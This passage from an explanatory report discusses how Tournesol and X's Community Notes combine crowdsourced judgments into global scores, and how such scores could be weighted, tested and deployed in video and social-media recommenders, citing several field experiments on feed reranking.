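Allouah and colleagues want a guarantee that also covers videos with few judges. They call it Lipschitz resilience. Adding or removing one judge must never change the result by more than L, or by L times the judge's voting right if judges have different weights. Their solution is the quadratically regularised median. If x is a judge's score for a video and w is the judge's voting right, the combined score is the value of m that minimizes:

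m² ÷ (2L) + sum over judges of w × |m − x|

This works like a tug-of-war. Each judge pulls the combined score towards their own score with a force equal to their voting right, however far apart the two scores are. The first term pulls the combined score back towards zero with a force of m ÷ L. If all the judges are still pulling upwards when these forces balance, the combined score is L times their total voting right. The score stops rising when it reaches the judges' own scores, because they then stop pulling it upwards.

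The next table shows the result when L is 0.1, everyone has a full voting right and the software treats the scores as certain. The third column gives the result on Tournesol's scale from −100 to 100, using the formula 100m ÷ √(1 + m²). The last column shows what happens if ten hostile judges each give the video −100.

| Judges who all give 5 | Combined score | Score on Tournesol's scale | Combined score after the attack |
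|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.9 |
| 20 | 2 | 89 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | 98 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 98 | 5 |

The attack never moves the combined score by more than 1, which is ten times the limit for one judge. With 20 honest judges, the same attack would have moved a plain average from 5 to −30. With 100 honest judges, it has no effect on the combined score, because they still outweigh the attackers and the pull towards zero.

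A judge has less influence on the combined score when their own score is uncertain. For example, if a judge's only comparison of a video is a win halfway along the slider, the video's raw score is 0.86, with a downward uncertainty of 2.6. In the full formula, that judge pulls on a combined score of zero with about 31% of their voting right. A win at the end of the slider would raise this to about 62%. This limits the damage from one careless comparison, but it also leaves casual judges with less influence than their full voting rights would give them.

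This protection puts videos with few judges at a disadvantage. For example, a superb video that three judges each score at 6 gets a combined score of 0.3, while an adequate video that a hundred judges each score at 1 gets a combined score of 1 and ranks higher. The adequate video would rank higher even if the three judges had also scored it and all preferred the superb one.

With so few judges, how much they like the video hardly affects its score. Three judges who each give a video 1 produce the same 0.3 as three who each give it 6. The score is in effect the number of approving judges minus the number of disapproving ones. Since the average Tournesol video had been in only about 11 comparisons by September 2024, many of the site's scores probably depend more on how many people judged a video than on how good they thought it was. This favors videos from popular channels over good videos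 in less common languages or on specialist subjects.

A larger L would help little-known videos but make attacks easier. Hoang and colleagues considered values of 0.05 and 0.2. They feared that at 0.05 only videos with a very large number of judges would get a noteworthy score, and noted that at 0.2 three contributors could push a video's score above 40 on the site's scale. They expect to change L as the platform grows.

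### When judges really disagree

Scaling removes the disagreements that come from how people use numbers. What remains is disagreement about the videos, and a platform has to decide whose view prevails. Imagine four videos and three groups of judges, whose scores are already on a common scale:

| Video | 60 judges | 30 judges | 10 judges | Median | Average | 20% quantile | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
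| Partisan essay | 3 | −3 | −3 | **3** | 0.6 | −3 | −3 |
| Farming advice | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | **2.4** | 0 | 0 |
| Sketch mocking a small group | 2 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 1.4 | **2** | −4 |
| First-aid guide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The 20% quantile is the score a fifth of the way up the list of judges' scores, ordered from lowest to highest. The last column ranks each video by the opinion of the group that likes it least. Each rule puts a different video first, and we could not tell which rule is right by collecting more data about the judges' opinions.

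With the median, the 60 judges decide the result, however strongly the others object. The average gives weight to strong feelings, so it can help a minority with a pressing need, such as the farmers or the students who want to know about grants. But it also rewards exaggeration, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The 20% quantile protects any minority that makes up more than a fifth of the judges, but not the ten people the sketch mocks. Ranking by the least satisfied group protects them too, but it lets any group block a video, and someone has to decide which groups count.

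Tournesol aims to penalise polarising videos. According to Hoang and colleagues, it combines judges' scores using a resilient version of the 20% quantile instead of the median. They say this favours videos that the community agrees are good over ones that half the community considers excellent and the other half very bad.

It isn't clear how strong the penalty was in practice. The paper's formula has its two weights the wrong way round, so as printed it would give the 80% quantile, which favours polarising videos. With the weights corrected, an approving judge would pull a score up with only a quarter of their voting right. A video would then need approval from at least nine fully trusted judges to reach 20, the minimum score for a recommendation. But the paper gives the minimum number of judges as three, and also refers to three contributors taking a video past 40. Both claims require approving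 judges to pull with their full voting right.

The team tested the effect of the quantile on 484 videos that each had at least 100 comparisons from at least ten contributors. They loosened the resilience limit so that the number of judges would matter less, then varied the quantile from 10% to 80%. As one would expect, the videos that fell furthest in rank were political or dealt with polarising subjects such as eating meat. The quantile may also penalise videos for their subject rather than their faults, because an accurate video about beef's effect on the climate could fall in rank only because a quarter of the judges don't like its conclusion.

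Protecting minorities also makes sabotage easier. Suppose ten fully trusted judges approve of a video and a crowd of fake accounts tries to lower its score. Tournesol's rules limit the fake accounts' combined voting rights to 3. Under the resilient median, the trusted judges outweigh them 10 to 3, and the video can still score about 57. Under the corrected 20% quantile, the trusted judges' upward weight shrinks to 2.5, so the fake accounts outweigh them and the score falls just below zero.

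Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a platform can use a low quantile without knowing which judge made which comparison. Their method learns a range of possible scores for each item, and a wide range suggests that people disagree about the item or are judging it by different standards. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When one version of the model ranked answers by their average score, it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 32.1% of test cases. Ranking answers by a score near the bottom of their range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The two standards in this data were known and sharply opposed, so disagreements about videos may be harder to detect.

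### Approval across divides

A low quantile depends on how many judges object to an item. In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, it also matters who objects. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The system looks for notes approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

It uses ratings instead of comparisons. At its core is a model that splits each rating into parts:

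rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their ratings by finding people who tend to like the same notes. If a note's good ratings come mainly from people who share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for them, and they raise the note's helpfulness score only a little. X shows a note as helpful if that score is high enough.

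Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. For simplicity, we assume that the overall average and every rater's generosity are zero.

| | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Plain average | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note both sides like | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The one-sided note has the higher average because its supporters outnumber its critics. In the model, its ratings are 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The first 0.5 is its helpfulness, so the note both sides like scores higher. The larger group gets no advantage from its size in this example. The real algorithm also limits how extreme its estimates can be, so its results would be less clear-cut.

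This way of measuring agreement can also miss a small group's objection. A single viewpoint number captures only the main division among raters, which is often political. If the ten people mocked by the sketch are spread evenly across that division, their objection looks like random disagreement and the sketch may still pass. A low quantile would miss them too, because they are too few.

The evidence that Hoang and colleagues cite about Community Notes is discouraging, but it dates from 2023. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found that introducing the system didn't reduce engagement with misinformation on Twitter, and they blamed the slow approval of notes. Hoang and colleagues also cite reporting in *Wired* that coordinated disinformation groups had infiltrated the system. The finding about engagement concerns the system as a whole, so a note could still reduce a post's spread once the note appears.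 Slow approval would also matter less for recommending lectures than for correcting breaking news.

Tournesol could apply the same model to the individual scores it already calculates, treating each score as a mixture of the video's quality and how closely the video's viewpoint matches the judge's. This would require several judges from each side to score the same video, but most of Tournesol's videos don't have that many judges in total.

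## Using the scores in a recommender

Designers can use global scores in a recommender in four main ways. They can rank videos by score alone, add the score to the recommender's existing objective, train a model on the judged videos to predict scores for the rest, or use the judgments to work out which engagement signals to trust.

### Ranking by score alone

Tournesol takes the simplest approach, using a browser extension to put the videos its contributors recommend on the YouTube home page. The project's 2021 paper, *Tournesol*, describes a version of the extension that also showed a video's global score next to its likes and dislikes. Ranking by score needs no data on what the viewer clicks or watches, so it doesn't directly favour videos that make people want to keep watching.

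A recommender that relies on these scores can only recommend videos that people have judged. Tournesol treats a video without comparisons as having a score of 0, and it recommends nothing that scores below 20. Hoang and colleagues call this "a form of presumption of non-recommendability". A strict ranking by score would also keep the same videos at the top until judges changed their minds, which suits a library of good videos better than a feed people open several times a day.

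### Adding the score to an existing objective

A platform could keep its present recommender and add the global score as one more term:

total = predicted watch time + w × global score

Suppose a prank video has a predicted watch time of 8 minutes and a global score of 10, while a lecture has a predicted watch time of 5 minutes and a global score of 60.

| Weight on the score (w) | Prank | Lecture | Ranked first |
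|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | Prank |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 8 | Prank |
| 0.06 | 8.6 | 8.6 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 9 | 11 | Lecture |

The prank's predicted watch time is 3 minutes longer, but the lecture scores 50 points higher, so the lecture ranks first once w exceeds 3 ÷ 50, or 0.06. The weight sets how many minutes of predicted watch time one point is worth. At 0.06, the platform would give up one minute for about 17 points.

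The platform also has to decide how to treat videos without a score. If it counts them as 0, an unjudged video with a predicted watch time of 10 minutes ranks above the prank but below the lecture when w is 0.1. Any video with a positive score then gets a bonus that an equally good unjudged video doesn't.

Tournesol's displayed scores compress the differences between high-scoring videos. In a weighted sum, they would strongly separate mediocre videos from good ones but barely separate good ones from outstanding ones. This may be what a platform wants, since mistakes about which of two good videos is better do little harm.

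### Choosing the weight

On commercial platforms, employees choose the weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that these employees rely on user surveys, their own judgment and A/B tests, which show different versions of the recommender to randomly chosen groups of users. The weights they choose can be badly wrong. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Its internal research later found that the high weight on the angry reaction had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

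*Choosing the Right Weights* also derives a rule for setting weights. It assumes that the goal is to rank the item a user would value more on reflection above the one they would value less. The best weight on each signal is then proportional to:

average gap in the signal between the better and the worse item ÷ variance of the signal's error

A signal should therefore get more weight if it separates good items from bad ones, and less if it is noisy. Suppose the better of two videos typically leads by 2 minutes of predicted watch time, with an error variance of 4, and by 20 points of global score, with an error variance of 100. Dividing each lead by its error variance gives weights in the ratio 2/4 to 20/100, so w should be 0.4, which ranks the lecture well above the prank. If only a few people had judged each video and the global score's error variance were 1,000, w should be 0.04, and the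 prank would rank higher.

This is a reason to give more weight to scores based on many judges. However, Tournesol already pulls a video's score towards zero when few people have judged it, so a platform that also gave such scores less weight would penalize those videos twice.

Milli, Pierson and Garg tested the rule on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they used weights estimated from the previous month to rank links with at least 100,000 views. They had no direct measure of value, so they assumed that a "love" reaction showed that a user valued a link, and they valued other reactions by how closely those correlated with love. By this measure, their weights produced more value than both Facebook's real weights and weights that ignored noise.

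That result depends heavily on the assumption about love, since people can love a heart-warming story that is false. The new ranking also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality websites, which is more impressive because the researchers hadn't optimized for either. But no users saw the new ranking, so the test doesn't show how people would react to it.

A platform could use the formula to narrow down the weights worth trying, then test a few of them on real users. The tests would have to run for months, since Facebook's and YouTube's experience with quality scores suggests that a short test can give the wrong answer.

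But the formula can't determine how much a viewer should give up for other people's benefit. It concerns value to the user, whereas Tournesol's default question is about what deserves a wide audience. One option would be to have a panel choose the weight through pairwise judgments too, by comparing two complete feeds built with different weights and picking the one the platform should use.

### How much of YouTube has a score

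A weight on the score has no useful effect if hardly any candidates have a score. By September 2024, Tournesol's contributors had scored over 35,000 videos. The research firm Omdia put YouTube's total at 29 billion at the end of 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *youtube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026*, 2026). The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) gives an earlier estimate of about 14 billion public videos.

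Most of these videos don't need a score because almost nobody watches them. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool based on random samples of YouTube, in which a video with 150 views ranks in the 68th percentile. Omdia found that the least-watched 99% of videos account for 9% of viewing time. The remaining 1%, about 290 million videos, is therefore a fairer comparison.

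| Set of videos | Size | Share with a Tournesol score |
|---|---|---|
| All of YouTube, end of 2025 | 29 billion | About 1 in 830,000 |
| Public videos, 2023 estimate | 14 billion | About 1 in 400,000 |
| Most-watched 1%, end of 2025 | 290 million | At most about 1 in 8,300 |

The last row assumes that every video on Tournesol is among the most-watched 1%, so the true share is probably lower. The figures are also more than a year apart, but only enormous growth in Tournesol since 2024 would change the conclusion.

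If a recommender drew 500 candidates evenly from the most-watched 1% of videos, only about one feed in 17 would contain a judged video. Judged videos would appear much more often for a viewer whose tastes resemble those of Tournesol's contributors, but for most people the extra term would rarely change the feed.

Volunteers can't close this gap. The average Tournesol video has about 11 comparisons. Matching that for 290 million videos would take about 1.6 billion comparisons, since each one covers two videos, and over 80 million contributors as active as the current average.

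A platform could instead focus on subjects where bad recommendations do the most harm. Judging the 100,000 most-watched health videos to the same standard would take about 550,000 comparisons. At $2.50 each, roughly the price of a paid judge's time, these would cost about $1.4 million, which a company of YouTube's size could afford.

### Predicting scores for unjudged videos

A model trained on the judged videos can extend the judgments much further. It predicts a global score for every other video from features such as the channel, the description or the words spoken. The 2021 *Tournesol* paper suggested analysing video captions, but warned that this would probably require a larger database than the project had. With any model that learns from features, praising a video could lower that video's own score unless the features meet strict conditions.

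Language models make this more practical because they can process a whole transcript and have been trained on a lot of text about most subjects. Designers could give a model some judged pairs as examples and have it compare new pairs. Epstein and colleagues used a language model in a similar way to label the values in posts on X.

Checking such a model is difficult because it can't match every judge when judges disagree. The sensible test is to hide some comparisons during training, then check whether the model predicts them as well as another person would. If two judges agree on 75% of pairs, a model that agrees with a judge on 72% is nearly as good as a second judge, but 72% would be a poor result if two judges agreed on 95%.

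Platforms have had mixed results predicting survey answers, but their models predicted individual tastes. An average judgment may be easier to predict because differences between people partly cancel out.

The hidden comparisons also have to include the kinds of videos the recommender will have to rank. Tournesol's contributors mostly compare good videos, so their judgments cover few scams or conspiracy videos. A model trained on those judgments could do well on Tournesol's own data and still give a high score to a slick advertisement for a fake cure. For a better test, researchers could also take a random sample of unjudged YouTube videos, weighted toward widely watched ones, and pay people to compare them.

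Prediction also creates a security problem. Hoang and colleagues say that, for security reasons, contributors currently affect only the scores of the videos they compare. Tournesol limits voting rights separately for each video. If a model learned from everyone's comparisons, a group of fake accounts could praise a hundred obscure videos promising miracle cures and teach the model to favour thousands of similar videos that the group had never compared.

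### Learning which engagement signals indicate value

Judgments can also help a platform interpret the engagement data it already has for every video people watch. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) developed a method for this and applied it to notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. One of the three worked at Twitter, one was an intern there and one was a paid consultant.

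The method starts from an anchor, a signal whose meaning the designers assume. On Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often" button, which the designers assumed nobody presses on a tweet they value. The designers also assumed that people valued half of all notifications.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of all notifications are unvalued, and people press the button only on those. If they press it on 1% of all notifications, they press it on 2% of unvalued ones. Suppose they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications whose tweets they retweet. Then 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10%, of those are unvalued, so a notification has a 90% chance of being valued if the user retweets its tweet.

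The simple version fails for clicks. People often have to open a tweet to find out that they dislike it, so they might press the button on 3% of the notifications they click. This would mean that 150% of clicked notifications were unvalued, which is impossible. The researchers' simplest model had this problem with almost every behaviour.

They fixed it by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the person had already opened the tweet. To estimate that chance, they compared notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm with notifications sent at random, and assumed that none of the random ones were valuable. The table gives some of the probabilities from their final model.

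| What the user did | Estimated chance that they valued the tweet |
|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | 0% |
| Clicked the notification in the app | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 95% |

The order looks plausible except for replies, which Epstein and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to people's values. Someone who enjoys an argument won't press "See less often", so the anchor doesn't separate quarrels from good conversations. Milli, Belli and Hardt checked only whether the estimates were plausible as a set. They suggest comparing them with users' survey answers as a further test, but didn't report doing so.

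Pairwise judgments could be a better anchor. For every pair of videos that judges had compared, a platform could measure how engagement with the preferred video differed from engagement with the other. If more viewers usually finished the preferred video but it drew no more replies, the platform would raise the weight on finishing and lower the weight on replies. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate these weights by treating each video's score as a weighted sum of its engagement signals.

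Estimating how much weight to give each signal could make good use of a small dataset, because a platform needs far fewer comparisons to estimate ten weights than to score a million videos. But the weights might not transfer from science lectures to music or cooking, and creators could still inflate whichever signals turned out to matter. A video that nobody has watched would have no signals.

### Fitting recommendations to one viewer

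A global score measures how widely a video should be recommended, not whether it suits a particular person. Nadia wants the painkiller lecture to reach more people, but she has no reason to watch it again. The lecture is also a poor recommendation for someone who doesn't speak the lecturer's language.

Tournesol gives users some choice through sliders that set how much each criterion counts. Suppose a lecture scores 80 for reliability and 10 for entertainment, while a sketch scores 30 and 70. With equal weights, the sketch ranks higher, with 100 points to 90. If a user doubles the weight on reliability, the lecture ranks higher, with 170 points to 130.

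Sliders let people say what kind of quality they want, but not which topics interest them. A chess player and a gardener with the same settings would get the same list. In 2021, Tournesol also gave some contributors recommendations based on their own scores. These scores covered only videos the person had already compared, so the recommendations couldn't help them discover new ones.

A recommender with data on people's interests can combine it with the global score in several ways. In the next table, relevance is the estimated chance that a particular chess player will be interested in a video. One column shows the relevance plus 0.005 times the global score. The last column leaves out videos with a global score below 20 and ranks the rest by relevance.

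| Video | Relevance | Global score | Weighted sum | Rank with a minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess lesson | 0.9 | 25 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Vaccine explanation | 0.2 | 80 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Conspiracy theory about a chess champion | 0.95 | −40 | 0.75 | Not shown |

With the weighted sum, the conspiracy video ranks above the vaccine explanation because the player is so likely to be interested in it. Requiring a minimum score excludes the conspiracy video however relevant it is, but also excludes every video that nobody has judged. A platform with many unjudged videos could keep them by excluding only videos with clearly negative scores.

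A recommender might do better still by using relevance to choose the subjects and the global score to choose among videos on each subject. The chess player would get the highest-scoring chess videos instead of a vaccine explanation. Specialist videos, which have low scores on Tournesol because few people judge them, would also be at less of a disadvantage, since they would compete mainly with each other.

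However, platforms usually estimate relevance from engagement, so these methods can bring back the problem that the judgments were meant to solve. A platform could partly avoid this by estimating relevance from the topics and channels people say they want to follow. In 2021, the Tournesol team left open how to design good personalized recommendations.

### Relying too much on an imperfect score

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. One reason is statistical and applies even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model's errors in predicting scores vary as much as the true scores do, and both follow bell curves. Then, on average, half of a video's predicted lead over the average video is error. The highest-ranked video is probably still good, but its true score is probably lower than predicted.

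The problem gets worse if the model occasionally gives a video a score that is far too high. A recommender that searches millions of videos for the highest predicted score will put those mistakes at the top. The more videos it searches, the more of its top results may be errors.

The best protection is probably to have people check the results. The model could pick out 1,000 promising videos from millions, and paid judges could compare them before the platform promoted them widely. If each video appeared in ten comparisons, the judges would make 5,000 comparisons, which would cost about $12,500 at $2.50 each. The platform could also cap the bonus from a high score, so that a mistaken prediction of 100 helps a video no more than a prediction of 60.

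A recommender that used only the global score could make poor recommendations, even if the score were measured perfectly. If w were 10 in the earlier example, the lecture would score 605 and the prank 108, and watch time would hardly affect the ranking. Viewers might get a feed full of admirable videos they didn't want to watch, and stop using the platform.

### How creators respond

People who make videos will adapt to whatever the recommender rewards. After Facebook changed its ranking weights in 2018, its own researchers reported that European political parties felt forced to make their messages more negative.

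*Choosing the Right Weights* models this behaviour with two producers who compete for the top position. Each puts effort into inflating a signal in proportion to the signal's weight, and less effort if the signal is hard to inflate. Both end up making the same effort, so the order is the same as if neither had tried. The user is no worse off, but the producers have wasted their effort.

The result assumes that this effort doesn't improve the content, but under Tournesol's criteria some of it probably would. A creator who wants a higher reliability score can check facts and correct mistakes, which helps viewers. The creator could also wear a white coat and list references that don't support the claims. Which is easier depends on how carefully judges examine the videos, so a platform that wants better videos has a reason to recruit judges who can tell the difference.

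Creators can also ask their fans to join and vote for them. Tournesol's rules limit this, because fans without trusted email addresses or vouches have no more influence than fake accounts. But a popular science channel whose audience includes many academics with trusted addresses could still recruit influential voters.

Judges drawn at random would be harder to mobilize. A platform could also change its weights from time to time, although Milli, Pierson and Garg caution that regular updating isn't always the best response to strategic behaviour. It's also hard to measure how creators respond, because a platform can't easily show different rules to different creators while their videos compete in the same feeds.

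### Judgments that go out of date

A video about vaccine guidelines may be accurate when judges compare it and wrong two years later. Hoang and colleagues' method represents a comparison as two videos and an answer, without a date, so an old judgment counts as much as a new one. The video would keep its score until enough people judged it again, which might never happen.

A simple remedy is to reduce the weight of each comparison as it ages. If the weight halved every two years, a four-year-old comparison would count a quarter as much as a new one. But comparisons are scarce, and this would also discount good evidence about a geometry lesson that is still correct. It would be more efficient to ask for new judgments only on subjects that change quickly, such as medicine and politics.

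New videos have the opposite problem, because Tournesol recommends a video only after at least three contributors have compared it, and its software takes about 40 minutes to recalculate the scores. The 40 minutes don't matter for a lecture, but a news report could be out of date before three people have watched and compared it. The recommender could use a predicted score until they have.

### Getting into a commercial recommender

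Most of these methods need the platform's cooperation. Outsiders can't add a term to YouTube's objective or see its candidate videos and predicted watch times. They struggle even to find out what is on the platform. Zheng and colleagues explain that researchers mostly study popular or recommended videos because neither YouTube nor TikTok offers an adequate way to draw a representative sample. They cite an audit of TikTok's official research tool in which over 55% of the supposedly random videos dated from a Saturday.

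They sample YouTube videos by searching for random fragments of video addresses until they find ones that exist. This method could supply the random sample needed to test predicted scores, but recent changes to YouTube's access policies have interfered with it. They also say that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which is meant to give researchers more data, has been implemented unevenly. Access to data wouldn't give outsiders any control over the ranking.

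Large platforms already make similar use of some human judgments, such as responses to Facebook's survey about viewers' interests and the ratings behind X's Community Notes. But neither measures which videos or posts people think deserve a wide audience. The deployment Hoang and colleagues report is on Tournesol's own platform.

A company has reason to hesitate, because putting the lecture first in the earlier example lowers predicted watch time by three minutes. The company might regain that time if better recommendations kept people coming back for longer, but it would need a long field experiment to find out. An outside project can change only the feeds of people who install its extension, and they are probably the viewers who were already dissatisfied with YouTube's choices.

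## Testing whether recommendations have improved

If a company added judges' scores to its recommender, someone would have to check whether people's feeds got better. The easiest test is to check the scores against comparisons the software hasn't seen, which a programmer could do in an afternoon. The most demanding is a randomized trial with thousands of people. The easier tests are good at catching failures, but a system can pass all of them without making its users better off.

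### Predicting hidden comparisons

The weakest test counts how often the judge in a hidden comparison preferred the higher-scoring video. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best possible result is usually well below 100%, because judges disagree.

If two judges picked at random agree on 75% of pairs, a model may still agree with a randomly picked judge on more than 75%, because it can always give the majority's answer instead of copying one judge. The highest agreement it can reach depends on how the judges' disagreements are spread across pairs, and the table shows the two extremes.

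| | Disagreement on every pair | Disagreement on half the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| How judges answer | 85.4% prefer the same video in each pair | Unanimous on half the pairs, split evenly on the rest |
| Chance that two judges agree | 0.854² + 0.146² = 75% | ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75% |
| Best possible accuracy | 85.4% | 75% |
| What an accuracy of 72% implies | The model gives the majority's answer on 81% of pairs | The model gives the right answer on 94% of the unanimous pairs |

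A model with 72% accuracy has a lot of room for improvement in the first case and little in the second. A project can find out which case it is closer to by asking many judges about the same few hundred pairs. A model that also uses information about who is answering, as Tournesol's individual scores do, can exceed both limits. It still can't reach 100%, because a judge doesn't always give the same answer twice.

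The result also depends on which comparisons developers hide. If they hide comparisons at random, the model has usually seen other answers by the same judge about the same videos. Hiding all of a judge's comparisons tests whether the global scores predict a new judge's answers. Hiding every comparison of a video checks the scores that a model predicts for unjudged videos, which is a harder test. The hidden set has to be fairly large, since a result of 72% on 1,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

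In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's accuracy with human disagreement on a related task, rating posts for 19 basic values. They had GPT-4o rate 4,562 posts from X that people had already rated for Epstein and colleagues. The model's ratings differed from the human average by 0.95 points on a scale from 0 to 6, while one person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07.

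The model matched the group slightly better than a typical member did. This is easier than it sounds, because each person was giving their own opinion and had no reason to guess the group's. A model that gives common answers will match the group better than most individuals do.

Accurate predictions of the judges' choices also can't show whether the judges are right. If they all trust a doctor who confidently promotes a fake cure, a model predicts their choices more accurately by giving his videos high scores.

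### Agreement between judges

Measuring how often judges agree tests the question and the judges, regardless of what software is used afterwards. If they agree about 50% of the time, as coin tosses would, they may understand the question differently or have no settled view. Agreement of 75% is halfway between chance and complete agreement.

Average agreement can hide differences between groups of judges. Suppose half the judges are on the left and half on the right, and that two judges agree on 90% of pairs if they are on the same side and 60% if they aren't. Two random judges are equally likely to be on the same side or on opposite sides, so overall agreement is again 75%. The average alone doesn't reveal the political split, so a project should also report agreement within and between groups, which requires knowing which group each judge belongs to.

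A platform can also check its finished scores by randomly splitting the judges into two halves and calculating global scores from each. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6, a standard formula implies that the full group's scores would correlate at about 0.75 with those from a second group of the same size and kind. Anyone could try this with Tournesol's public data, but they would need to compare videos with similar numbers of judges. Tournesol pulls the scores of videos with few judges towards zero, which could otherwise make the two halves look alike even if the judges' opinions had little in common.

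People who resemble each other agree most easily. A few hundred fans of the same science channel might agree about nearly everything, but a public health official and a mechanic might find the fans' favourite videos unwatchable.

### Asking people who weren't judges

A platform can test whether recommendations have improved by showing people who were not judges two unlabelled feeds, one ranked using the judges' scores and one ranked without them, and asking which they prefer. The platform should randomize the order of the feeds and have people watch some of the videos before they answer, because otherwise they are only judging titles. If 55% prefer the new feed, the platform needs about 400 answers before the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

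Comparing two feeds differs from asking people about one item at a time, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets, because individually good videos can still make a repetitive feed. But the comparison measures a first impression, and someone may choose the worthier feed in a test and never open it at home.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people could recognize a feed that reflected particular values. In the first, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that collected about 270 posts at a time from their For You feed on X. The researchers then ranked the posts by one of each person's strongest values, such as caring, and showed the top 20 beside the top 20 in X's order. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of that value in 76.1% of trials.

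In the second experiment, 250 people set their own weights, using up to 19 sliders that ran from −1 (show less of this value) to 1 (show more). The software ranked the posts by the weighted sum of GPT-4o's ratings. People who changed one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, while those who changed more than one recognized it 61.5% of the time. Neither experiment used judges' comparisons, since the language model supplied the ratings and each user chose the weights.

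### Why a different feed may not be a better one

The researchers also compared the new order of the posts with X's order for the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. Each person had four test feeds, for a total of 188. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06. Kendall's tau is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.06 means the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs.

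Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. The correlation alone can't support this, because randomly shuffled posts would have an average correlation of 0, and a carefully designed feed would score almost the same.

The sliders did have an effect. When some participants compared their feed with a shuffled version of the same posts, they could still recognize their own about as well. But participants were asked which feed matched their chosen values, not which they preferred, and each person used the system for only one session. Like Tournesol's, these sliders leave out people's interests. X's order presumably takes interests into account, and this alone would make the two rankings differ.

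The same caution applies to Tournesol. Its recommendations probably look very unlike YouTube's, and so would a list of videos about drainage.

### Field experiments that changed people's feeds

Randomized trials give the strongest evidence. They assign feeds at random, so a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the feed. None of the trials so far has used scores trained on crowdsourced comparisons, but three recent ones tested feeds that ranked posts by their content as well as by engagement.

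*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

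The extension changed nothing for the first three days of the ten-day experiment. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts to people's feeds. Each experiment had its own control group. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

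Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger trial, with 9,386 people over six months from September 2024. Their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds that participants saw on a computer. It used one of five algorithms, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
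- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that contradicted common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to find valuable and interesting.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news sources on subjects related to the person's feed.

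Diverse Approval comes closest to measuring what deserves a wide audience, but a language model estimated how an average member of each party would answer.

A third trial took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues randomly gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the same election, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), a press release about a paper in *Nature*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and one was chronological. The third gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly, and more to posts likely to start a constructive discussion.

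| | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use | Effect on experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 | No significant change in the 2024 version; some loss in the published one | Less anger and sadness while scrolling, but no difference afterwards |
| Stray and colleagues, average of all five algorithms | 1.5 degrees less difference between feelings about the two parties | 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 less on Reddit, but 19 more on X | Slightly worse (0.038 SD) |
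| Northwestern University, third feed compared with the engagement feed | A more accurate idea of how inappropriate others find toxic posts | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment of Bluesky after the election |

The effects on attitudes are small. When Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts, people's feelings warmed by about two degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding hostile posts cooled them by 2.5 degrees, as one would expect if the posts were responsible.

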